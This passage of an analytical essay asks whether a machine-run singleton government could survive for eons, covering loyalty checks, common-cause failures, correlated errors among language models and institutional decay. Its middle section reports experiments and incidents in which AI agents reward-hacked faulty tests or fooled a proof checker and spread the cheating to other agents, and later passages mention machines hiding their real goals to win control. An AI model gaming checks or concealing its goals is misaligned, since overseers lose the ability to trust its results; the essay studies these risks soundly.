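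Hanson gives good reasons to doubt that competition would produce one superorganism covering the whole world. They are weaker reasons to doubt that an existing singleton could last, because without competitors it could survive even if it wasted most of its resources on checking loyalty. His doubt that values can be separated from the rest of a mind is harder to answer, because if he is right, the checks might fail however many resources the singleton put into them. There is also a moral objection to resets if the copies can suffer or have lives worth continuing. Finnveden and his co-authors acknowledge this, but they want to know what an unscrupulous government could do as well as what a good one should do.

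### Cancer and contagion

An animal's body is also a society of near-identical copies, and cancer is one way such a society can fail. When a cell divides, it sometimes makes a copying error that its descendants inherit. If the error makes them multiply faster, they can crowd out healthy cells and kill the body, even though the cancer usually dies with it. A rogue program could similarly destroy a singleton if it gained more copies and computing power by neglecting its work.

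Machines have some advantages over cells. Forethought's report notes that natural diseases evolve because copying errors give natural selection variation to act on, and that error correction could almost eliminate such errors in software. Machines would still diverge through experience, but resets would remove many of those differences, and inspectors could watch for faults that seemed to copy themselves.

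The inspectors would not have to catch every rogue program. Suppose each rogue program turns into two unless inspectors catch it first. If they have at least an even chance of catching each one, every outbreak eventually dies out. If they catch only 40 percent, an outbreak that starts with a single rogue program has a one-in-three chance of growing without limit.

Bad behaviour can also spread without any copying errors, because machines may learn it from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which was faulty and failed any correct program. Agents were told not to bypass the tests or write code tailored to them, and to stop and explain if they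 could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for example with code that recognized the test and returned the wrong answer it required.

Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams whose members could read each other's previous work, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before there was any work to read. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the shared record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

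Other experiments tested what made cheating more or less common. The starting rates differ because agents saw different instructions and records.

| Change | Cheated without it | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| One accepted cheat appears in the record | 44% | 96% |
| A notice says that an audit reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| One warning appears in the team chat after an unlabelled cheat | 76% | 15% |
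| Two warnings appear in the team chat | 76% | 3% |
| An agent saw an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, then starts a new problem | 32% | 70% |
| A fresh agent starts the new problem with only the earlier agent's notes | 32% | 39% |

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the latest work of six neighbours. After three rounds, 30 percent of agents were cheating when honest agents stayed silent, but only 12 percent were when honest agents posted warnings. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. On the next problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

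These results are worrying for a singleton partly because the AI models themselves never changed, so comparing each agent's program with the stored original would have revealed no problem. Inspecting the agents' work was only a partial defence. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

The results for fresh agents support resets, since the earlier agent's notes carried over little of the effect. But a reset would help less if the shared record still contained the bad example. Warnings worked well before the system had accepted a cheat and poorly afterwards. In one experiment, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning when the record labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20 percent when the cheat had no label. A singleton might therefore need to correct its records as carefully as it resets its machines.

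Susceptibility also varied greatly between models. About four-fifths of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A singleton might be able to build similarly resistant machines, but if it used only one kind, they could all share some other weakness.

Vaid's experiments are good evidence that bad behaviour can spread through groups of current AI agents, but weak evidence about whether a singleton would fall. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Some agents seem to have treated the system's acceptance as permission, and others may only have learned a method that worked, neither of which amounts to a plan to overthrow a government.

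Cheating has also spread in less controlled settings. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that one agent in a group trying to prove mathematical conjectures found a way to fool the proof checker. The system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, so other agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. In another incident, agents encouraged each other to cheat through a message board. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that the agents probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, bad examples may spread cheating partly by encouraging machines already inclined to misbehave.

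### Watching everyone else

A singleton might also rule over humans or machines that didn't share its goals. If loyal machines did all the essential work, these subjects could not bring it down by going on strike. They would have to attack it, and the singleton could watch for that.

Forethought's report considers assigning a loyal machine to watch each outsider constantly. In 2022, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year. Watching eight billion people would have cost several times the world's economic output. But the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. A decade at those rates would reduce the cost to between $300 and $15,000 per person per year.

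The report suggests much less surveillance would probably be enough. The singleton would mainly have to stop outsiders from building weapons that could threaten it and from leaving for unclaimed space, where they could build a rival. It might also have to suppress certain ideas, if hearing them could make its own machines disloyal. Outsiders could still change policy through elections, if the singleton allowed them to vote.

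A machine cleverer than its guard would be harder to watch, because the guard might not understand what the machine was doing. The singleton would therefore have to keep the best AI for itself or ban anything better than its own. If it used only human-level machines because they were easier to trust, it would have to enforce a ban on smarter ones for as long as it lasted.

### How strong the case is

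In Forethought's report, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most confident about preserving information and preventing outside disruption. They can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift, so they are less sure that machines would stay loyal. They also have some doubt about cybersecurity. They are especially confident that a society could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could give up growth and new technology to do so. Over longer periods it would also have to travel through space, survive unpredictable physical events and perhaps deal with aliens. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

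The writer Holden Karnofsky had earlier relied on lock-in to argue that this may be the most important century in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he acknowledged that his main discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the missing detail, but mainly by proposing a remedy for each known danger. The remedies might interfere with each other or fail in ways nobody has thought of, and no experiment can last long enough to rule this out.

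Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) objects that no agency can prevent every threat to itself. The end of the universe would probably destroy any agency, whatever it did. Vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light, might do the same. But these events would also destroy a divided civilization, so they give neither arrangement an advantage.

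A singleton has better long-term prospects if the remedies might work perfectly than if they are certain to leave the same average risk. Suppose they are equally likely to work perfectly or to leave a one-in-a-million risk of internal collapse each year. The singleton then has about a 50 percent chance of avoiding internal collapse for a billion years. If the yearly risk were certain to be one in two million, the average of those two possibilities, the chance would be effectively zero. To avoid internal collapse for that long, a singleton would therefore need a design that eliminates rebellion almost entirely.

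## How a fault shared by every part could end a singleton

A singleton could perish even if all its machines stayed loyal, because loyal machines can share a fault. In engineering, a single point of failure is a part whose loss stops the whole system. It can be a place, such as the only vault that holds a government's stored goal. A singleton can remove that weakness by keeping copies of the goal around a thousand stars.

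Those thousand sites may all run the same design, and if it contains a flaw, a single event can stop them all. They may also all carry out the same fatal order. Backups protect only against the loss of a site, and majority voting doesn't help either, because copies with the same flaw produce the same wrong answer.

### Why extra copies stop helping

A common-cause failure happens when several parts fail for one shared reason. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such failures can defeat the purpose of having spare parts, and that the nuclear industry led research on them from the 1970s.

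The simplest standard model separates failures that strike one copy from failures that strike them all. Suppose each of *n* copies fails with probability *q* in a given period, and a share *B* of those failures comes from a cause common to every copy. The common cause strikes with probability *Bq*. Without it, the system fails only if all the copies happen to fail separately, which has probability ((1 − *B*)*q*)^*n*. The total is about *Bq* + ((1 − *B*)*q*)^*n*. With *q* at 1 percent, the chance of losing everything is:

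| Copies | No shared causes | 5 percent of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 100 billion billion | about 1 in 2,000 |

Adding more copies can't bring the risk below *Bq*, which is 1 in 2,000 here. If the period is a year, the system lasts about 2,000 years on average. Fewer than one failure in 14 million could come from a shared cause if the system is to have an even chance of lasting a billion years with each copy as unreliable as before.

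The model is crude. Real causes often affect some copies and spare others, and *B* is hard to measure. But it shows that after the third copy, almost all the remaining risk comes from what the copies have in common, so a singleton would have to focus on that.

### Identical backups

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. It carried two identical units for tracking its motion, one active and one in reserve, and both ran software from the older Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, and a number related to that speed exceeded 32,767, the largest value the software could store for it. The reserve unit shut down first, and the active unit shut down a fraction of a second later for the same reason. The main computer then processed an error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard to one side.

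The reserve unit would have been a good defence against a broken component, but it ran the same software, so it could not protect against a software flaw.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. The crashes grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks in many countries. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines could not restart normally, and technicians had to repair them by hand. Apple and Linux computers kept working because the fault affected only the Windows version of CrowdStrike's software.

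These two cases apply to far more capable systems better than most evidence from present-day computers does. Two exact copies of a program that start in the same state and receive the same input will produce the same output, however clever the program is. Greater intelligence should make flaws rarer, and a clever system might notice a failing method and try another, which Ariane's units could not do. Neither case shows how many flaws would survive in software that superhuman engineers had tested for centuries. Recovery in 2024 also depended on people, whom the fault could not disable. A singleton made only of machines might have nobody unaffected by the fault to restart it.

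### Programs that fail together though nobody copied them

An obvious remedy is to have several teams write the program separately, in the hope that each version will have different flaws. Knight and Leveson tested this idea in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same written requirements and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before it entered the experiment, where it was tested on a million more.

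Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 succeeded in more than 99.9 percent of tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together in about 126 tests. They did so in 1,255, and in two of those tests eight versions failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one version. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer remembered only one of these cases.

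Versions from different universities failed together too, so the students' shared classes can't explain the whole effect. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working alone make mistakes in the same places. When they asked the programmers which parts were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Hardware can fail in the same way. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triple system.

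The experiment covered one short program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated it with AI agents in place of students. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program good enough to include. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of the million tests, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Most of the faulty programs failed on two requirements about fitting three points inside a circle, and agents from different companies used the same wrong circle.

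Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst trio failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Sixty-eight percent of trios never failed, and the rest averaged about 416 failures each. Voting removed the mistakes peculiar to one program but almost none of the shared ones, much as the formula predicts.

A singleton would find it hard to prove that its versions were more independent than these. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required reliability is extremely high. To be 95 percent confident that joint failures happen less than once in a billion years, a tester would need about three billion years of operation without a joint failure. A million test systems could provide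 that in 3,000 years, but only if the tests included every kind of event that the real systems would meet.

### Mistakes that AI models share

Today's language models are closer to machine minds than a missile program is. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often they make the same mistake, comparing 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33 percent of the time. On a second set of questions, with 349 models and usually more answer options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors than others. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

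Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found among 130 models that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If this trend continued, the most capable minds would make the fewest mistakes but share more of those they made.

Evidence from programming tests is more mixed. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write solutions to 224 problems. The stronger models failed in more distinctive ways than the weaker ones, although repeated attempts by one model still tended to fail the same tests. Voting among five programs achieved 44 percent of the improvement expected if their failures were independent, but only 24 percent when one model wrote all five. Failures coincided more often on extreme inputs, such as the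 largest values allowed. This is a bad sign for a singleton that has corrected its everyday mistakes, because its remaining faults would be in unusual cases.

The results from multiple-choice questions could have another explanation, since two models may fail together only because a question is hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the data Kim and colleagues used and allowed for each question's difficulty. Most of the apparent similarity shrank, and some turned slightly negative. Goel and colleagues, by contrast, had concluded that difficulty did not explain much of their trend.

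Jo and colleagues don't claim to have settled the matter, because they had to estimate how hard each question was from the models' own results. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects will simply look hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models did not seem to share errors. The similarity appeared only when they added other companies' models.

A singleton built on one design would have no differently built mind to compare itself with, so it might be unable to tell a blind spot from a hard question. It would discover some of its errors from their consequences, as when a badly designed bridge falls down, but it couldn't learn that way from an error that killed everyone. Whether minds make the same error because they share a quirk or because the question is hard matters less for survival than for statistics, since the error could kill them all in either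 case.

We can also measure the problem by how many independent forecasters a group is worth. According to *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. If the errors of any two copies have correlation *r*, *n* copies are worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasters, which never exceeds 1/*r*. At the measured correlation of about 0.68, even a million copies would be worth fewer than 1.5.

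Using models from several makers may do little to prevent shared faults. *Hidden Clones* (2026) estimates that 17 models that work with both images and text are worth fewer than three independent voters. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Possible reasons include overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar architecture. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while a group of other leading models averaged 0.90.

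All these models learned from much the same human writing, so their errors may be more alike than those of minds that developed around different stars. But future minds would still share the laws of physics and mathematics, and the parts of a singleton would also share its history and its goal. The measurements make it unsafe to assume that *B* is tiny just because the minds have different names or makers, though we can't estimate *B* for such a civilization from them.

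### A hack that works only where power is central

An accidental flaw causes harm only when something triggers it, but an enemy can search for the flaw and trigger it deliberately. In Forethought's report, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call cybersecurity their main uncertainty about how much control a dominant government would need, because some hacks might cause worldwide problems if power is centralized but not in a more decentralized world.

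They don't develop the point, but it threatens an important part of their case. Overwhelming force and widespread copies are supposed to keep their government safe from weak opponents, but a hacker who could forge an order from the top would need no force. The government's own machines would carry out the destruction, and having more of them would make it more thorough. Error correction would ensure that the forged order arrived intact. The signed messages that let a council survive many traitors would also stop protecting it once somebody could forge the signatures.

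A singleton has some advantages here. It faces only the opponents its surveillance has missed, whereas independent powers have to defend themselves against rival governments with enormous resources for finding flaws. It could require several separately guarded keys for any dangerous order. It could also keep some archives switched off and disconnected so no message could reach them, although some other machine would then have to decide when to switch them back on.

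A singleton with a million years to check its code might prove that no message could make its machines break certain rules, but the proof would hold only if the hardware behaved as the proof assumed. A singleton would have fewer attackers than a divided civilization, but one successful attack could take over all of it. Which of these matters more depends on whether mature computer security favours the attacker or the defender, and nobody knows which it favours.

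### All the eggs in one basket

Even a perfectly secure singleton could make a disastrous choice. Bostrom points out that states can go bad too, but that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilization does. When one of several independent states adopts a ruinous policy, rivals may overtake or invade it, some of its people may leave, inventions from elsewhere may reach it, and reformers can point to a neighbour that does better. A singleton would have no neighbours to limit the damage in these ways.

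A cruel singleton might last as long as a kind one, however, and a foolish one could survive many of its mistakes because no competitor would exploit them. Bostrom's point matters for survival only if the singleton slowly decays or makes a decision that destroys it, such as running a dangerous physics experiment or giving every mind an upgrade that turns out to be fatal. If one of several separate powers made such a mistake, the others could carry on, provided the damage stayed within its borders.

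### Building one government from different parts

A singleton might try to protect itself by reducing what its parts have in common. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) offer some evidence that varied designs would help. They compared text from 38 models by compressing it. If two models' answers take up much less space when compressed together than separately, the models probably produce text in similar ways. The most different pairs by this measure had about half as many shared wrong answers beyond chance as the most similar pairs.

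Halving *B* is useful, but it only halves the minimum risk, from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000 in the earlier example. Superficial variety may achieve even less. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), retraining a model from a different random starting point added the equivalent of only about a tenth of an independent judge. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from a different model family shared no fewer errors with the model it backed up than a checker from the same family did. A singleton would therefore have to measure how its designs fail instead of assuming that different designs fail differently.

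A singleton could also change only a few machines at a time, which might have prevented most of the damage in July 2024. Forethought's report suggests giving important new information to a few copies first, then testing whether it has changed their goals. During the trial, the old design keeps running elsewhere and can take over if the new one fails.

Trials are best at catching flaws that appear quickly. The software that failed on Ariane 5 had flown successfully on Ariane 4, where the number that later caused the failure never grew too large. If a flaw is triggered only by an event that happens once every 10,000 years on average, a century-long trial has only about a 1 percent chance of revealing it.

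Independent interpreters of the government's goal could catch a mistaken ruling, but only if they didn't all make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading others without an answer key overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too. Machine inspectors could likewise approve a disastrous plan if they shared the error behind it.

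A majority vote may miss the right answer even when some members of the group have it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that at least one answered correctly on 98.4 percent of questions. A majority vote was right only 84.3 percent of the time, worse than the best single model at 90.5 percent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average, so they could often outvote the models that got it right.

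### When the parts differ enough to disagree

Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain different societies and regional diversity. These societies could try out policies and serve as examples to each other. But they could save the civilization from a fatal order only if at least one of them could refuse it. A society that could refuse the highest authority and defend its refusal by force would be a separate power, so the civilization would no longer be a singleton.

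Varied minds raise a milder form of the same difficulty, because minds that reason differently enough to avoid each other's mistakes will sometimes disagree about what the goal requires. Forethought's report favors interpreting the goal centrally to avoid such conflicts, but acknowledges that this creates a single point of failure.

A singleton could reduce the risk of a shared fault by varying how its machines think while keeping their goal the same. Engineers already do this with software when they have separate teams write programs for the same task, and they don't expect the programs to come into conflict. Doing this with machine minds would be much harder if Hanson is right that a mind's values can't easily be separated from the rest of it.

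A singleton's parts would share a goal even if their designs differed. Ron and colleagues traced some of the agents' failures to an ambiguity in the written requirements, which no choice of programming language could remove. A dangerous mistake in the singleton's goal would likewise affect every design, because each would exist to pursue that goal.

Another option is to let different minds stop an action but not start one. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two separately written programs control the signals, and the lights turn red if the programs disagree. A singleton could require several very different minds to approve any irreversible step. Because these minds would have only a veto, they would not become rival decision centres.

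If each of five minds had a veto and independently rejected 1 percent of good proposals, about 5 percent of those proposals would fail, a loss that a government without competitors could easily bear. If each mind also wrongly approved 1 percent of fatal proposals, and all five shared a twentieth of those errors, about 1 fatal proposal in 2,000 would still pass. Vetoes also help little when the danger comes from outside and doing nothing is fatal.

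### Rival powers with the same weakness

Having several governments doesn't by itself protect a multipolar society from shared faults. The machines that crashed in July 2024 belonged to many separate organizations that all relied on the same supplier. Competing AI companies have built models that share many errors. Machine factions might also copy successful designs, steal them, or inherit them from a common ancestor, along with flaws that long predate their conflicts.

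Rivalry could make a shared flaw more dangerous. A faction that found the flaw in itself would know that its enemies probably had it too, and could fix its own machines before attacking theirs. But factions also have good reasons to hide their designs and refuse each other's updates, which would make it harder for one bad update to reach everyone.

Suppose that flaws able to destroy a power cause a disaster once every 100,000 years on average, and that a tenth of these flaws exist in all five powers of a divided society. Shared flaws would then end the whole society at a rate of about 1 in a million per year. That is a tenth of the risk to a singleton with one design, but the society would still almost certainly not survive a billion years. A singleton that used the same five designs, each able to survive without the others, would face the same risk from these flaws. The five powers would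 still be better protected against a single fatal order, unless they all relied on similar minds for advice and separately made the same fatal decision.

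## Whether a singleton would decay without rivals

A government can also fail slowly, through faults that build up because nobody outside forces it to correct them. A singleton would have to correct its own faults without the conquest, emigration, borrowed inventions and foreign examples that Bostrom counts as checks on a bad state.

Rivalry helps a civilization as a whole more than it helps any one government in it. Conquest ends a failing state but puts its territory under a better-run one. A state can also improve without being conquered, by importing inventions and following good examples.

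All these processes would probably be weaker among advanced machines. A divided civilization is most likely to survive where defence is strong, but strong defences would also protect a decaying faction from its rivals. Imported inventions would stop helping once every faction knew all the useful technology. Emigration and example depend on minds that want a better life than their government gives them, and a faction of machines built to share one goal might have no such minds.

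Rivalry may also protect independent thought. Hume, in *Of the Rise and Progress of the Arts and Sciences*, argued that division into small states limits both the power of rulers and the authority of famous thinkers. Neighbouring states that trade but are jealous of each other don't readily accept each other's opinions. He contrasted this with China, a vast empire where one teacher's authority could spread everywhere. He thought learning there had advanced less than its long history should have allowed.

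This problem could be severe in a singleton made mostly of copies of one mind, because an argument that convinced one copy would convince nearly all of them. The singleton could keep research groups apart until each had reached its own conclusions. Those groups could disagree about physics without becoming separate powers, but they would still depend on a government that might dislike their answers.

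### Why some systems rot

The economist Robin Hanson gives a more general reason to worry in his Overcoming Bias post *Will World Government Rot?*. He compares systems that improve with age to systems that "rot", or become harder to change usefully. Life on Earth as a whole has kept accumulating innovations and spreading into new environments, and industries with many different firms keep growing and inventing. But individual organisms decline after they mature, and software becomes so hard to modify that its owners eventually discard it. Hanson thinks legal systems, individual firms and empires rot too. Industries also innovate much less when a few firms dominate them or when they face intrusive regulation coordinated across the world.

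Hanson suggests that this decay comes from a loss of modularity. A system is modular if people can change one part without changing the others, as a carmaker can redesign a windscreen without touching the brakes. When circumstances change, people often have to adapt several parts at once and make them fit each other. Anyone who later changes one of those parts must change the others too. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Rot*, a conversation with the philosopher Agnes Callard, Hanson admits he has no good explanation for why adaptation creates so many of these links. He relies on his experience of writing software, where he says it plainly happens.

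A simple model shows how such links could stop change. Suppose each change forces *r* further changes on average, and each of those can force more. If *r* is below 1, one intended change requires an average of 1/(1 − *r*) changes in total. That is 2 when *r* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If *r* starts at 0.5 and every adaptation raises it by 0.001, an intended change requires 10 changes after 400 adaptations and 100 after 490. After 500, *r* reaches 1 and the average becomes infinite. A government could therefore seem fairly flexible for most of its life and then quickly become very hard to change.

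Designers can slow the decay by "refactoring", which means simplifying a system's structure without rewriting most of it. The emperor Justinian did something similar for Roman law. Hanson thinks refactoring works less well each time and only delays the system's end.

The computer scientist Daniel Lemire disagrees, and Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Software Rot?* quotes his counterexamples. Programmers have repeatedly patched the Linux operating system and the Apache web server, yet both still run much of the internet, and Lemire considers modern Linux thousands of times more flexible than the original. Hanson replies that such systems last because their basic architecture suits a stable problem. If a new problem needs a different architecture, people usually have to start again. This is plausible, but it makes his theory hard to test, since anyone can explain a system's survival by saying its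 problem must have been stable.

Hanson gives two reasons why wider governance might increase rot. A world government could have many parts that have to match, like a single firm or a large program and unlike an open industry. It would also face less outside competition, so its officials could spend more effort fighting over wealth, suppressing dissent and protecting their own positions. He doesn't conclude that a world government would certainly rot, and he asks whether a very simple, modular one might avoid it.

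### Whether machines could avoid it

Perfect memory would not prevent this kind of decay. As Hanson points out, a program can rot even if none of its bits change, because the world around it changes. The error correction that could preserve a singleton's goal for a billion years would not keep its institutions flexible. Restarting its machines from saved copies would help more, but the fresh minds would still inherit the same tangled laws and software.

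Overcoming Bias' *More Than Death, Fear Decay* describes some exceptions to the tendency of systems to rot. Designers sometimes report stopping rot in systems that are small and simple, work in a stable environment, or receive enormous redesign effort. Some generalist species also seem to have kept their ability to adapt over very long periods. If all species had lost that ability at similar rates, life would eventually have died out. Hanson suspects that preventing rot has continued to require substantial resources, because if evolution had an easier way, individual organisms would be protected too.

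He infers that anything that lasts for eons must have some level that doesn't decay, and he thinks people who imagine an eternal superintelligence have overlooked this. In a divided civilization, that level could be the competition between factions, which might continue even if every faction eventually decayed. A singleton would need a highest authority that didn't decay, or a safe way to replace one that did.

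Several of these exceptions could apply to a singleton. One that did little except ban war would have few rules that could become tangled. Its environment might also become very stable once there was nothing left to invent. Hanson cites software for calculating with matrices (grids of numbers), which still works after decades because the mathematics hasn't changed. A singleton could also spend most of its wealth on redesign without losing ground to a competitor.

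The singleton could also rebuild itself from scratch, the way software companies rebuild old programs, but each rebuilding would carry some risk. Suppose the singleton in the simple model adapts once every 10,000 years and rebuilds itself after every 100 adaptations, which returns *r* to 0.5. An intended change would then never require more than 2.5 changes on average. But it would have to rebuild itself 1,000 times in a billion years. For an even chance of surviving every rebuilding, the risk of a fatal mistake each time could be no more than about 1 in 1,400.

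### Rulers who never need replacing

A government might decay without falling. Forethought's report draws on the economist Caplan's work on communist states. In Econlib (2005), Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes had been short-lived by nature or by accident. In his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he attributes their short lives to problems that future regimes might solve.

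Caplan argues that the Soviet Union and Maoist China changed course because some of their new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, not because their systems had become unworkable. Communist rule was very secure when Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people to death, and reforms began when conditions were comparatively good.

Rival countries mattered because they influenced those leaders, who, as senior officials, were especially likely to see life abroad for themselves. A regime could cut off contact, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it could no longer borrow foreign ideas. It would fall behind until its neighbours could remove it at little risk to themselves.

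A totalitarian world state would escape this dilemma, because it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan thinks stagnation could even make it more stable, since officials can more easily follow a rule against all change than work out which changes would threaten them. He guessed there was a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. He put the chance at 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries didn't decrease, and at 25 percent if only one country remained.

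Rivals don't help much if they are all equally bad. Caplan discusses George Orwell's *1984*, in which three totalitarian empires fight endlessly and none offers its neighbours a better example. More countries would mean more chances for one to become freer and make the others look bad. If each power independently had a 5 percent chance of being a good example, the chance of having at least one would be 14 percent with three powers and 64 percent with 20. A machine civilization divided among three powers might therefore risk war while gaining little from competition.

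A singleton of ageless machines might remove both of Caplan's causes of change. Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if medicine had kept them in peak condition. Sandberg's finding that the average dictator would gain little from an end to ageing is consistent with this, because Stalin and Mao faced no serious internal threats.

But a machine government would face something like a succession whenever it upgraded its leading minds. A new version might decide to reform the system, as Gorbachev did. The government could avoid this by refusing all upgrades, but that would be safe only if it never needed new abilities.

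Intelligent machines could also work out that a better society was possible without seeing a foreign example, but whether this changed anything would depend on what they wanted. Soviet officials could lose faith in their system because they cared about wealth and happiness as well as communism. Machines that cared only about preserving the existing order would have no reason to reform it, however miserable it was.

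Caplan reports Bostrom's suggestion that a democratic world government might protect people from global totalitarianism better than today's divided world does. Caplan replies that any world government would probably begin as a democracy. If it later became totalitarian, no free country would be left to make it look bad.

### Competition inside a singleton

A singleton need not resemble the governments that Caplan studied. Bostrom argues that only some singletons would be rigid, inefficient and unimaginative. A superintelligent one might increase its internal diversity with evolutionary algorithms, which create many variations and keep the most successful. This is a good answer to the claim that every singleton must decay, but a weaker one to Hanson's concern that large systems usually rot unless something prevents it, since software can rot without a bureaucracy.

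Internal contests could partly substitute for outside rivals. Hanson favours contests like those in sport, where the organizers set the rules but don't tell teams how to train. A singleton could give a thousand colonies the same task, let each choose its own methods, and then test the best methods on copies of its institutions before adopting them. The colonies would need no armies, so the contests wouldn't have to create new powers.

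However, a singleton that ran contests among its colonies wouldn't compete in them itself. If its judgement had decayed, the colonies would learn to satisfy a bad judge. Callard once expected competition for jobs and journal space to produce excellent philosophy, but she now thinks it has mainly made applicants and papers look alike. A singleton's contests would reward only what it measured, whereas independent states can succeed in ways that nobody had thought to reward. Vaid's experiments also show that some machines will cheat to pass a test.

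A singleton could go further and let contestants compete to replace its highest authority, as in an election. The order would survive the change of ruler, and a decayed government could not stay in power forever. But the old ruler would have to give up control, and the new one might have won by hiding its real goals. Contestants would have more reason to hide their goals as the pressure to win increased.

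Hanson's other essays on Overcoming Bias suggest that outside rivals may not be essential to preventing decay. *Dangers of Competent Governance* argues that stronger governance would reduce competition and might let cultures drift into dysfunction, but that a competent government with the right goals could reverse the decline. *The End of Culture* proposes that societies deliberately steer their cultures instead of relying on accidental variation and selection. A singleton could do this if it knew which changes would keep it healthy.

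Hanson's *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, on Overcoming Bias, suggests that capitalism could make AI cultures evolve strongly enough to end harmful drift, unless people shielded the AIs from capitalism or tied them to human culture. The competing firms wouldn't have to be sovereign, so a singleton could contain such a market, but the singleton's highest authority would still be outside the competition.

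### Collapse or lasting stagnation

In *A Brief Chat on World Government*, an online dialogue, one speaker thinks a well-constructed world government could survive without competitive pressure. The other replies that it might survive without being competent or benevolent. Both could be right, because a system can get worse at its work without becoming more likely to end.

Writers often use the same evidence for stagnation and collapse. Older firms grow more slowly, but Hanson cites research showing that their death rate doesn't depend on their age. Government agencies may decay for decades and still survive, because critics can't point to a clearly better alternative. Old software usually disappears when someone writes a replacement. In these cases ageing weakens a system, but the system ends only when a competitor or successor replaces it. A singleton has no outside competitor, so this evidence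 suggests lasting stagnation more than collapse.

Other evidence does suggest collapse. Callard objected that her body would eventually fail even if nothing hunted her, and Hanson agreed that decay can end in internal failure, as when a heart stops. He also cites a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues on the vulnerability of ageing states in premodern societies. But those states generally had neighbours or other outsiders to contend with, so their fall doesn't show how long they would have lasted alone.

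A singleton with a constant hazard rate of one in ten billion per year would have an even chance of lasting about seven billion years, however badly it governed. If decay doubled that rate every million years, the singleton would have an even chance of lasting only about 12 million years.

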